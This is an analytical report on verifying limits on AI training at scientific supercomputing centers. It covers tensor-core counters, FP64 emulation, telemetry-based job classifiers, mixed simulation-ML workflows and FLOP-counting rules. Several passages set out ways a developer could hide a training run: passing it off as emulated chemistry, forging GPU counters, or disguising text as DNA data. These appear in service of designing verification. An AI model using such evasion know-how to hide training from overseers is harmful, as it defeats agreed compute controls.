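Mary (2025), a numerical analyst, warns of another problem in emulated FP32. Ordinary FP32 units round to the nearest number, so upward and downward errors partly cancel, but tensor cores always round toward zero. If most of the data are positive, the errors accumulate in one direction. In a sum of a million terms, the total error could approach a million rounding units instead of about a thousand. Programmers can avoid this by adding the results in blocks or outside the tensor cores.

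The disagreement over memory seems less serious. Malaya said AMD's data showed emulation using about twice the memory for the matrices. Ernst conceded that emulation can use more memory, but said the overhead applies to one operation at a time, usually on matrices of a few gigabytes, and not to the whole application.

AMD's other objection matters more to an inspector. Malaya estimates that emulation offers minimal benefit for 60% to 70% of scientific workloads, because they rarely multiply large matrices. These workloads mostly do vector arithmetic, which applies the same short calculation to long lists of numbers. Fluid dynamics and much of a climate model work this way. Ernst argued that a higher peak speed is not always useful, because memory speed often limits real programs.

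Matsuoka is more optimistic and argues that FP8 could perform most of the computation in the main types of matrix-heavy calculation at FP64 accuracy. His results come from a model and depend on several conditions, and he lists exceptions. One is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which physicists use to break a field into waves. On a B300, he expects the emulated version to take five to seven times as long as the chip's memory speed alone would require. Another is multiplication by a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros), which for now runs better on the native FP64 units.

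If Malaya's estimate is roughly right, the counters will remain useful for most scientific jobs. Ocean, weather and fluid codes will keep using the ordinary FP64 or FP32 units. Programs for quantum chemistry and some materials research, which multiply large dense matrices, will look more like AI. An inspector should compare the counter readings with the job's declared method. Heavy tensor use in a conventional ocean model would need an explanation, such as a neural network inside the program, but in quantum chemistry it might be routine.

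### What the readings can still prove

Heavy use of native FP64 units remains good evidence of simulation, because a developer has little reason to train a model 15 or more times slower than necessary. On most NVIDIA chips, a cheater who trained in FP64 to imitate simulation would lose nearly all of the machine's speed. The cheater could instead disguise a training job by running unneeded FP64 work on the same chips, so the inspector should also check that the tensor cores are idle. Idle tensor cores are stronger evidence than FP64 use because they limit how much training the chips could have done, even if the declaration is false.

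Heavy low-precision use no longer shows that a job is training, because inference and emulated FP64 or FP32 can produce it too. For a while, the number format may help an inspector tell emulation from training. Much of the early emulation software uses 8-bit integers (INT8), which are poorly suited to training, and NVIDIA's chips count integer tensor work separately. But Mukunoki points out that the planned GB300 systems, which use the B300, process INT8 at only about a thirtieth of the speed of FP8, so emulation on those chips will have to use the same formats as AI training. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists a counter for FP8 work, but that counter could not distinguish emulation from training.

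Emulation also increases the number of operations. Suppose a chemistry group needs 3 × 10²² FP64 operations, which would take about 42,000 GPU-hours on Rubin chips at NVIDIA's emulated speed. At 37 FP8 operations per FP64 operation, the chips would perform 1.1 × 10²⁴ FP8 operations. The group has not trained anything, so it has not broken MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But an inspector who used the tensor counter to estimate the largest possible training run would get a figure above that limit, even though the project is fairly small. Because training and emulation both register on that counter, a dishonest center could also pass off a training run as emulated chemistry.

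Declarations could reduce this ambiguity by stating whether a job uses emulation and with how many slices or divisors. The inspector could then ask the center to repeat a short part of the job with emulation switched off, which fits the MIRI draft's provision for re-running declared work. If the job is a real simulation, the tensor cores' low-precision activity should fall to almost nothing, the FP64 reading should rise, and the results of the two runs should agree to many digits. Without emulation, the matrix calculations in a ten-minute sample would take about an hour on Rubin at the published speeds, and could take most of a day on a B300.

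## Recognising applications from job telemetry

An inspector can't ask a center to repeat every job that keeps its tensor cores busy, so a less demanding check has to come first. One option is to work out which program each job ran, which computing centers have tried to do for years for reasons unrelated to AI agreements. In 2026, two research groups used similar methods to detect AI training and reported accuracies of 97% and above, but their test programs had little in common with the work of a large science center.

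### Why centers want to know

Most centers have only a rough idea of what runs on their machines. Users compile their own programs and submit them under names such as "a.out", which many compilers assign by default. The same source code also produces a different file with each compiler and choice of settings. *Taxonomist* (Ates, Tuncer and colleagues, 2018) lists several uses for knowing which program a job is running. A scheduler could keep apart programs that compete for the network, and a center planning its next machine could choose hardware to suit its most-used programs. Knowing the program also helps staff find faults, because a job that behaves differently from earlier runs of the same program may have hit a bug or a broken part.

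Centers also want to catch misuse. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes how researchers used a US National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency in 2014. Mining resembles a hidden training run in that both use computing time granted for other research. But a miner has to evade the center's staff, while the staff may help hide a secret training run if a government orders it.

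### From measurements to a name

The software that Ates and colleagues built, Taxonomist, works as follows:

1. Every second, monitoring software records 721 measurements on each node, covering its processors, memory and network traffic.
2. After the job ends, Taxonomist discards the first and last 40 seconds, when the program is starting up or closing down.
3. It reduces each series of measurements to 11 statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the spread. That makes up to 7,931 numbers per node.
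4. It compares these numbers with earlier runs of known programs. For each known program it has a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees that vote on whether the new run matches.
5. If at least 75% of the trees in a forest vote for a match, Taxonomist returns that program's name. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

Studies of this kind usually report an F-score, which combines two measures. Suppose 100 jobs ran a certain climate model, and the software gave that name to 90 jobs, 81 of them correctly. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

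F = 2 × 0.90 × 0.81 ÷ (0.90 + 0.81) ≈ 85%

Ates and colleagues tested Taxonomist on Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, with 11 benchmarks, small programs that imitate scientific codes. When the earlier runs covered every program and input, its F-score rounded to 100%, compared with 93% for an older method that used only power readings. When they removed one program from the earlier runs, Taxonomist usually labeled it "unknown", as it should. It did worst on BT and SP, which solve similar equations and which it tended to confuse.

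Taxonomist was then tested on five cryptocurrency miners, a password cracker and 58,366 ordinary jobs from 28 Volta users. It had been trained on only the 11 benchmarks, so "unknown" was the correct label for all of these, and it gave that label almost every time. This shows that it rarely mistakes an unfamiliar program for one it was trained on. But an inspector would have seen the same label for a miner as for six months of legitimate research. To tell them apart, a center first has to record labeled runs of its users' programs.

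Recognition can also work with far less data. In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (2021), Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues took their idea from Shazam, the phone app that identifies a song from a short recording. They averaged one memory metric over the second minute of each run, rounded the result and looked it up in a table. In their example, the FT benchmark gives 6,000 on every node, and the LU benchmark gives 8,300 or 8,400. On part of the Taxonomist data, the best metrics reached F-scores above 95%, and the answer was available two minutes into the job rather than after it ended.

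The lookup did worse with unfamiliar inputs. One benchmark, miniAMR, produced values of 7,800, 8,000 or about 11,000 depending on the problem size. Users of a real climate model choose their own region and grid, so a table built this way would need many entries for one program. *ARcode* (2023) uses more of the data, turning the measurements into small images that an image-recognition network classifies.

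### Comparing program files

The program file is another clue, and a center can examine it before the job starts. An ordinary hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if a single byte changes. Fuzzy hashing divides the file into pieces and hashes each one, so similar files get similar codes. Software can then score the similarity of two files from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical).

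In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) tested application recognition on 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications at the University of Basel. They hashed each file's raw content, its readable text and the names of its functions. The function names were by far the most useful, probably because programmers seldom rename functions between versions. The average F-score was 90%.

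The classifier was less reliable with new software. Of 852 test files from applications it had no examples of, it labeled 75% "unknown" and gave the rest the name of another application. Some of these were not real errors, because the center had installed AUGUSTUS, a gene-finding program, under two spellings, and the test counted a match between them as a mistake.

File comparison has a more serious weakness for detecting AI. When a user runs a Python script, the program file is the Python interpreter, which is the same for everyone. Most AI developers write their training code in Python, so comparing program files would not distinguish training a large language model from running a script that plots rainfall.

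*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial solution. Its software, also named SIREN, attaches to each program as it starts and records fuzzy hashes, compiler details and the libraries in use. For Python, it lists the packages a script has loaded. An inspector could therefore see that a job used PyTorch, the most common library for AI training, although people also use it to run finished models.

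Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with SIREN on LUMI between December 2024 and March 2025. The researchers could identify all but one of the programs in the users' own directories from their file names or paths. The remaining program's fuzzy hashes matched a copy of ICON, a weather and climate model, with a score of 100 on all six features. ICON had also loaded software for two file formats common in climate research and a library from the EU's Destination Earth project, which supported the identification. Exact matching is often too strict for this purpose. One user, for example, ran 175 different versions of ICON's program files in 64 jobs.

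SIREN doesn't yet record programs inside containers, which package a program with all its supporting software. It also misses programs that have their libraries built in. AI developers use containers heavily, so a verifier would need to extend SIREN to cover them. LUMI has about 200 active users a month, and a verifier would need data from all of them, not only from volunteers.

### Power readings from outside the computer

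A verifier can measure power draw with a sensor outside the nodes, without running software on them. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Copos and Peisert put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 nodes and took 120 readings a second. They report precision of up to 97% and recall of up to 95%. Of ten benchmarks, six had F-scores above 85%, including three at 100%, but the worst scored 6%. The method worked best for programs that used the hardware heavily.

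Accuracy fell when the researchers added recordings together to imitate several jobs sharing the rack. This would matter less for a large training run, which would fill many racks by itself.

In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on a single IBM server. They reached an F-score of 98% for benchmarks whose parts share one memory, but only 85% for versions whose parts exchange messages. Large simulations pass messages between nodes, so the lower score is probably the better guide to results on a supercomputer.

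These studies all tried to tell one scientific program from another. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues, 2023) instead compared real simulations with machine learning on Perlmutter. The simulations typically drew more power on average, so high power use is not a sign of AI. The machine-learning jobs had regular swings in power at the end of each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. But developers of a large language model may use most of their text only once, so the runs that matter most to an agreement might not show this pattern.

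*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a public contest to identify jobs from their telemetry. The labeled data come from 3,430 jobs that trained 26 kinds of neural network on an MIT cluster. The paper's best random forest used seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use, over 60 seconds. It identified the network correctly 93% of the time with readings from the middle of a job, and 82% with readings from the start, when most jobs are loading data. An inspector might use such a classifier to tell an image model from a language model. But none of the labeled jobs are simulations, so the challenge can't show whether telemetry separates AI training from scientific computing.

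### How training appears in a chip's power draw

The centers try to identify the program, while the two governance studies of 2026 address the simpler problem of whether the chip is training a model. The studies' methods depend on the backward pass and the weight update, the two parts of a training step that inference lacks.

Training needs roughly three times the arithmetic of inference for the same number of tokens, and about three times the energy, because it includes a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a fundamental constraint, because a developer who skips the backward pass can't train the model. The ratio is hard to use by itself because a power meter doesn't show how many tokens the chip has processed, and a chip can run near full power during training or inference.

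The weight update produces a more distinctive signal, a brief dip in power draw at each step. Suppose a chip trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens per step. At the speeds assumed earlier, the forward and backward passes take about half a second. A common update method then reads four numbers per parameter (the weight, its correction and two running averages) and writes back three. In 16-bit numbers that is 112 gigabytes, which takes an H200 at least 23 milliseconds to move. Most of the arithmetic units are idle during this time because the update needs only a few operations per number, so the power draw dips about twice a second.

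### Two studies aimed at AI training

Rahman (MIRI) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) read nine standard counters once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. Unlike the precision counters described earlier, these counters do not show which number formats a program uses.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured only the electric current, but 10 million times a second. Their probe, a coil around the GPU's power cable, picks up the magnetic field of the changing current.

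| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to 8 GPUs per node | One H200 |
| Length of each sample | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Training | 867 runs | 510 recordings |
| Inference | 352 runs | 170 recordings |
| Non-AI | 185 runs | 250 recordings |
| Question | Training or anything else? | Training, inference or non-AI? |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

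Both groups used random forests in two stages, first to decide whether the work is AI and then whether it is training. Rahman and Tajdari's second stage uses changes in power and memory use over time, not their absolute levels. A separate test supports this choice. Rahman and Tajdari calculated how much arithmetic various inference programs do per byte fetched from memory. Of 286 configurations, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so that ratio can't identify training by itself.

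The classifier transferred well to new hardware. When tested on a GPU model left out of its training data, it was more than 99% accurate on ordinary workloads, whichever model was left out. A verifier could therefore use the same classifier when a centre buys new NVIDIA chips. It did a little worse with new programs, averaging 97.6% accuracy on ordinary workloads missing from its training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested on language models that the classifier had no recordings of. Its 97% accuracy was a large improvement on the 55% it would have scored by always answering "training". In their tests, nearly all of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second instead of 10 million, so a cheaper probe might be enough. Attaching it could be harder on a supercomputer. Their H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable,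 but machines such as JUPITER mount their chips on shared circuit boards, where an inspector would probably need another place to measure.

Disguising jobs made them harder to detect in both studies. A verifier would also have to protect the readings from the operator. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer can forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

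### What counted as non-AI work

A science center would mainly want to know how often these classifiers mistake a simulation for training. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which means that about 3 in 100 samples from other work looked like training. But most of that other work was AI inference. Their 185 non-AI runs consisted of:

- 65 scientific runs, such as fast Fourier transforms (FFTs) and n-body simulations, which calculate the forces between many objects;
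- 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining;
- 36 runs of 3D rendering or video processing;
- 34 recordings of an idle GPU;
- 14 others.

The scientific runs make up 12% of the 537 runs that were not training. If every run supplied the same number of samples and every false positive came from a scientific run, about a quarter of the scientific samples were misclassified as training. The true share is probably much smaller and could be zero. The overall false positive rate of 3.06% is consistent with both zero and a quarter, so a center shouldn't use it to estimate the rate for its own jobs.

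The rate also applies to 30-second samples, and a job that runs for a day contains 2,880 of them. If errors occurred at random, an inspector could nearly eliminate them by requiring most of a job's samples to look like training before flagging the job. But a simulation that resembles training in one minute will probably resemble it in the next, because it repeats the same steps. The inspector would then flag the whole job and every later job that ran the same program.

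Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI class is further from real scientific computing. It contains an idle GPU and 24 kernels, which are short routines that each do one thing, such as sorting a list, copying memory, generating random numbers or multiplying matrices. Two are Fourier transforms, and one multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector, which many physics codes rely on. Two others are parts of neural networks that the researchers ran separately. The researchers repeated each kernel throughout its recording. The inference recordings are also limited, because they include the stage in which a model reads its input but not the stage in which it writes an answer.

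A production climate model combines dozens of such routines in every time step. Some are heavy on arithmetic, while others leave the arithmetic units mostly waiting for data. A model that takes half a second per time step might therefore show a power dip twice a second, like the training run in the example. The dips may well differ in shape, but neither study appears to have tested this on a production climate or physics code.

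Weather data assimilation could be even harder to tell from training, because the 4D-Var method has the same sequence of forward, backward and update steps. A classifier based on this sequence might wrongly flag a national weather service's jobs several times a day.

Neither study used more than one node. On thousands of nodes, chips spend part of each step waiting for the network, which changes the pattern of power and activity. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain distinctive because the chips must exchange so much data. That is plausible, but some simulations also need a result from the whole machine at every step. An ocean model, for example, may add up values from all its nodes many times to calculate the pressure at the surface.

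Another gap is that both groups used only NVIDIA chips, while Frontier, LUMI and El Capitan have AMD chips and Aurora has Intel ones. Fugaku and LineShine have no GPUs to measure.

### Checking a declared program

For now, a science center could use these methods more safely to check a declaration than to search for training among unknown jobs. In the sample declaration, for example, the battery group assigned 430,000 node-hours on Aurora to simulations of atomic motion. Many groups run such simulations with a program called LAMMPS, which also turned up in the LUMI trial. The inspector would only have to check whether each job looks like LAMMPS, which is easier than choosing among 92 names. Taxonomist suits this task because it has a separate forest for each program. A program file that matches LAMMPS and telemetry that matches earlier LAMMPS runs would together be fairly good evidence that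 the job ran LAMMPS, and the inspector could spend more time on jobs that failed either check.

The center would need a library of labeled recordings. Copos and Peisert cite studies in which 10 to 50 applications made up 60% to 80% of the workload at many centers, so a small library could cover most of the machine's time. Staff would have to update it whenever a popular application changed substantially or the center bought new chips.

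The programs that remain unrecognised would still be a problem on a large machine. If they used a fifth of JUPITER's time, that would be about 41 million GPU-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's prohibition limit, needs about 700,000 GPU-hours at 40% of peak throughput, so the unrecognised jobs could include nearly 60 such runs a year.

An inspector shouldn't treat an "unknown" result as a sign of cheating. A doctoral student's new code will be unknown by definition, and research centers exist partly to run new codes. The center could ask for the source code, check the precision counters, and add a recording to the library once it understands the program. Jobs that train a neural network as part of a simulation would need a different check, because neither "training" nor "simulation" describes them fully.

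### A test on production codes

Much of the data for a better test already exists. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, 2024) groups more than 60,000 jobs from Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer by the shape of their power use. Kulkarni, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine scheduler logs with GPU counters to study VASP, a popular materials program, on Perlmutter. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* compares machine-learning jobs with others using long-term records from a national center. A verifier still lacks a single collection that has reliable program names, covers both simulations and AI training, and includes jobs on thousands of nodes. A center could build one by running SIREN or a similar tool alongside its existing GPU monitoring for a few months.

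The collection should include the cases most likely to cause mistakes:

- climate, fluid and fusion codes on anything from one node to several thousand;
- 4D-Var and other methods that run a model backward;
- quantum chemistry with FP64 emulation, which keeps the tensor cores busy;
- small scientific neural networks, in both training and use;
- language models in training, including runs on hundreds of nodes.

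The testers should keep every run of some programs out of the training data and test the classifier on those programs. If ICON appears in the training data, a classifier can learn to recognise ICON, and its success on another ICON job is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar ocean model. They should also report false alarms separately for each program and count them by whole job, since an average over short samples can hide one program that is wrongly flagged every time.

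The number of programs matters more than the number of jobs. Suppose the testers choose n programs at random from all those in use, and the classifier never mistakes any of them for training. The largest share p of all programs that could still cause false alarms, at 95% confidence, is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a classifier raises no false alarms when tested on 20 independent non-AI programs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 programs, but Rahman and Tajdari's data includes fewer than 20 distinct non-AI workloads. Even a low rate could produce many false alarms over a year at a busy centre.

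A test of this size would still take little computing time. Running each of 300 programs for ten minutes on 4,000 GPUs would use 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.2% of a year's capacity on the Swiss machine Alps. The test would add less than that to the machine's workload, because the center could record most of the programs during jobs that scientists were going to run anyway. An outside group should then run a blind trial, submitting simulations and training jobs in an order that the classifier's developers don't know.

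## Jobs that combine simulation and machine learning

A classifier that sorts jobs into "simulation" and "AI training" has no suitable category for a job that does both. Such jobs are now common enough to have their own software and survey papers. *AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance* (Brewer, Gainaru and colleagues, 2024) cites published cases in which adding AI made a simulation project at least a thousand times as productive, so scientists have a strong reason to keep combining the two.

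The survey sorts this work by where the AI sits relative to the simulation. A model can replace part of the simulation, steer it from outside, or run alongside it and analyze the output. Many projects do all three. For a limit on training, the model's position matters less than when its weights change, if they change at all. This can happen before or during the simulation.

### A surrogate trained beforehand

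A surrogate model is a trained model that replaces a computationally intensive part of a simulation. Modeling clouds is a typical use, because most clouds are much smaller than a climate model's grid boxes. One way to represent them is to run a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column of boxes, which is accurate but very slow.

In 2018, Stephan Rasp, Mike Pritchard and Pierre Gentine replaced those small simulations with a neural network. They first ran the slow version for one simulated year on an idealized planet covered by ocean. For every column and time step, they saved the state of the air and the heating and moistening that the cloud simulation calculated, which gave them about 140 million examples. They then trained a network with 570,000 parameters to predict the heating and moistening from the state of the air, and put it into the climate model in place of the cloud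 simulation. The new version ran for five simulated years at about 20 times the speed of the slow one.

The training took about 18 passes through the data:

6 × (5.7 × 10⁵) × (1.4 × 10⁸) × 18 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

One H100 at 40% of peak could do that in under half a minute. The weights never changed during the five simulated years, so the long job counts as inference and ordinary simulation under the MIRI draft. An inspector could easily check this by hashing the weights file before and after the job. Matching hashes would show that the job did not update that file, although it could still have trained some other model.

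The network failed on climates much warmer than those in its training data. Groups that use surrogates therefore retrain them fairly often, so a declaration of "no training" can become outdated within one project.

It is unclear how often scientists put AI inside their simulations. In *Accelerating Innovation with High-Performance Computing in the Intelligent Cloud*, a sponsored white paper from HBR Analytic Services, the analyst Bob Sorensen says that AI generally isn't written into existing simulation code and works more like a recommender that suggests which simulations to run. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Chien on a mixed method, in which a model jumps close to the solution and a traditional solver then computes it precisely.

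### A solver trained from end to end

NeuralGCM, which Google Research and its partners published in 2024, is a weather and climate model that is partly a physics solver and partly a neural network. They trained the two together:

1. The program takes the recorded state of the atmosphere at some past time.
2. The solver calculates large-scale air motion from the equations of fluid flow.
3. For each column of air, the network estimates the effect of everything too small for the grid, such as clouds.
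4. The program adds the two results, moves the state forward and repeats, for six simulated hours early in training and up to five days later on.
5. It compares the forecast with the recorded weather.
6. It works backward through every step, through the solver as well as the network, to find how each weight affected the error, and then updates the weights.

The simulation in this job can't be separated from the training. The solver has no weights, but the program runs it forward and backward only to improve the network's weights. On a plain reading, the MIRI draft's definition of a training run therefore includes the solver's operations. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token would miss them, so a developer would have to count operations directly or estimate them from chip time.

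NeuralGCM's training method closely resembles 4D-Var, but it adjusts the model's weights instead of the starting weather conditions. An inspector could tell the two apart by what the job saves at the end.

### A model that chooses the next simulations

DeepDriveMD is a framework for studying how proteins fold. Simulating every atom of a protein is slow, and most simulations spend their time in shapes scientists have already seen. DeepDriveMD starts many simulations at once and turns each protein shape into a table of which parts touch. It trains a small neural network to compress those tables, so that similar shapes end up close together. It then starts new simulations from shapes that are far from all the others and, as Brewer and colleagues describe, stops less productive simulations. The original version repeats the training in every cycle. Researchers have also used Colmena, a similar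 framework, to steer a search for battery electrolytes.

Here the training is a separate program, so its share of the chip time is easy to define but harder to see in the center's records. DeepDriveMD requests one large block of nodes from the scheduler and then assigns tasks within it, so the scheduler records only a single job. The log of individual tasks comes from the user's software. To measure training's share, a center would have to require that log and compare it with its own measurements of each node.

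The survey's last category, adaptive training, covers simulations that generate data for a model while the model trains, but its listed examples also include distributed training of large language models. A user could therefore truthfully describe a language-model training run as an "AI-coupled workflow".

### A force model retrained as the simulation runs

To simulate moving atoms, a program needs the force on each atom at every step. Quantum calculations give accurate forces but can take minutes per step. VASP, the materials program mentioned earlier, can learn a cheaper substitute as it goes:

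1. The current force model predicts the forces and estimates its own error.
2. If the estimated error is small, the program moves the atoms and goes to the next step.
3. If the error is too large, the program does the quantum calculation, adds the result to its data and refits the force model when it has collected enough new cases.

Early in the job the program refits often. Later it may run for thousands of steps without a quantum calculation.

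VASP's force model is a statistical fit, not a neural network, so the MIRI draft's definition of parameters would probably exclude it. Other programs follow the same cycle with neural networks, which the definition would include. Two chemists could therefore study the same crystal in nearly the same way, and only one would be conducting a training run under the draft. The training takes very little computation in either case, so the difference would matter only if a rule made any amount of training grounds for inspection.

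### Scientific models that are large training runs

Some scientific models train much like language models, with no simulation running during training. The table lists several. The FLOP figures for the protein and genome models are the developers' counts or estimates from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The figures for the weather models are estimates from the number of chips and the training time, at 40% of peak performance.

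| Model | Field | Parameters | Training data | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Aurora (2024) | Weather, air quality | 1.3 billion | Over a million hours of weather and climate data | 6 × 10²¹ |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | 37 million | 39 years of weather | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| Pangu-Weather (2023) | Weather | 4 models of 64 million | 39 years of weather | 5 × 10²² |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ |
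| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 98 billion | 2.8 billion proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Genomes | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Walrus (2025) | Fluids, plasmas and other physics | 1.3 billion | Simulations of 19 kinds of physical system | Not published |

Only ESM3 and Evo 2, both biological models, exceed the MIRI draft's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Evo 2 on JUPITER would take less than three days at 40% of peak. A training run with a scientific purpose can therefore be prohibited under the MIRI draft, although none of these models comes near the 10²⁵ FLOP at which two of the other drafts begin to require a license for training.

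Training Walrus, a physics foundation model from the research group Polymathic AI, almost certainly took far less compute than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 1.3 billion parameters, so reaching the limit would require about 130 trillion training tokens. Most of its data come from a 15-terabyte public collection that holds only about 4 trillion numbers.

Weather models have stayed small partly because the detailed weather record covers only several decades. That limit may not last, since a supercomputer can simulate as much additional weather as its owner wants. In 2024, researchers at Oak Ridge tested ORBIT, a weather and climate model with 113 billion parameters, on most of Frontier and reached 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This was a speed test, but a full training run at that rate would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

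### The Genesis Mission

The United States plans to combine simulation and AI on a national platform. President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House), told the Department of Energy to build it for "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference". The platform is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, and to offer foundation models for each scientific field and AI agents that automate research. It may also use synthetic data generated on the department's computers. The stated goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

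The order could not supply money or legal powers by itself (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, 2025), but funding has followed. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose a first group of 278 projects, 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October the total was 297. That month, companies including NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). The platform is less advanced. The order set a target of late August for a first working demonstration, and in September the department's web page *The Genesis Mission* still described the platform as being built.

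The Department of Energy's newest awards would be hard to label as either simulation or training. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects worth $159 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its fusion device, a simulation that operators can use to tune the real machine. A team led by MIT will combine AI with particle physics calculations. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on it.

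The department calls the AI in all these projects "Super Intelligence", including the AI that will manage underground heat reservoirs. A treaty against superintelligence would need its own definition of the term, independent of the department's usage.

Genesis also includes a large language model, Genesis-Science-1, which the American company Arcee is developing with the national laboratories. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" model that will write and repair code and recover when a simulation fails. Arcee promises to release the model's weights by the end of 2026. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* adds that the model will practice on simulation campaigns, old Fortran programs and computing schedulers, and that people will approve its use of resources.

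Arcee has not published how many FLOP it plans to use for training. If the model used 30 billion of its parameters for each token and, like Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the run would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because Arcee says it secured its own computing, an exemption for national laboratory facilities might not cover the program's largest known model, but an exemption for scientific purposes would.

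The order requires a yearly report on the platform's status, users, results and company partnerships, but not on the size of training runs. If the report included their total size, a verifier could compare that one number with hundreds of project declarations.

### Three ways to count a mixed job

Suppose a materials group uses 1,000 H100s for ten days and spends a tenth of the time retraining a neural force model. At 40% of peak, the chips could perform:

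1,000 × 864,000 seconds × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A tenth of that is 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. An agreement could count the job in three ways:

| Rule | Counted FLOP | Status under the MIRI limits |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole job | 3.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Count only the training part | 3.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Count only general-purpose models | 0 | Free |

Counting the whole job is the easiest option to verify, because an inspector needs only the scheduler's records. But the same 1,000 chips would reach the prohibition limit after 29 days, even if they had spent only an hour on training. Scientists would respond by separating training from simulation. They would lose nothing if a surrogate is trained beforehand, but they would lose the benefit of a force model that the program retrains as it runs.

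Counting only the training part matches the MIRI draft's definition and puts the example at about a thirtieth of the prohibition limit. Negotiators would still have to settle some details. All of a NeuralGCM training run should count, including the solver. Simulations that only produce training data should not count; otherwise most of a DeepDriveMD campaign would, and this rule would be no different from the first. *Keep the Future Human*, however, would count the operations used to prepare data. If a program retrains the same weights fifty times, the sessions should be added together.

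This rule's weakness is that the group itself reports the split. An inspector can reduce the problem by checking the whole-job figure first. In the example, that figure is below 10²⁴ FLOP, so the job could not have exceeded the limit even if it had trained the entire time. The split matters more for larger jobs. With 10,000 chips, the whole job comes to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would exceed the limit if training took more than 29% of the time. If the group declared 10%, a rough measurement would be enough, because the true share would have to be about three times higher to exceed the limit. A declared share of 25% is close enough to 29% that the inspector would need a precise measurement.

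The third rule affects scientific computing the least. It would also exclude ESM3 and Evo 2 no matter how large they were, and someone would have to decide which models are general-purpose.

### Can an inspector recognize a scientific model?

A model's output and training data are fairly easy to check for signs that it is narrow. A narrow model usually produces a narrow range of outputs. GraphCast produces 227 numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds, for each point on its map, whereas a language model scores every word fragment in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. An inspector can also open a random sample of the training files, and needs little expertise to tell wind measurements from web pages.

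A determined cheater could get around both. Evo 2's published software reads each DNA letter as one byte, in the same code that computers use for ordinary text, so it would accept English sentences unchanged. An inspector who looked only at the program would miss this. A developer could also disguise text as DNA by writing each byte as four letters. A typical word fragment of four bytes would then become 16 letters, so a model of the same size would need 16 times as much computation to read the same text. The developer could avoid much of the extra computation by regrouping the letters, but the inspector could see the regrouping in the code and compare samples of the data with public genome databases.

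A more ordinary difficulty is that a scientific model can start from the weights of a large language model. The Department of Energy (2026) invites research teams to adapt Genesis-Science-1, a large language model, into "lab assistants, simulation surrogates, scientific copilots". A surrogate made this way might train only on fusion data and output only plasma temperatures, so it would pass both tests, but its owner would still have the original language model. An honest developer would name the language model in the sample declaration's field for the starting model. To detect a false declaration, the inspector could ask for the first saved version of the weights and check whether they were random.

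A developer can also do the reverse and continue training a scientific model on text. It is unclear how much the earlier training would help, and for a weather model it would probably help very little. Genesis-Science-1 is an example of a simpler route. It is a general language model from the start, and its purpose is scientific only in the sense that scientists will use it.

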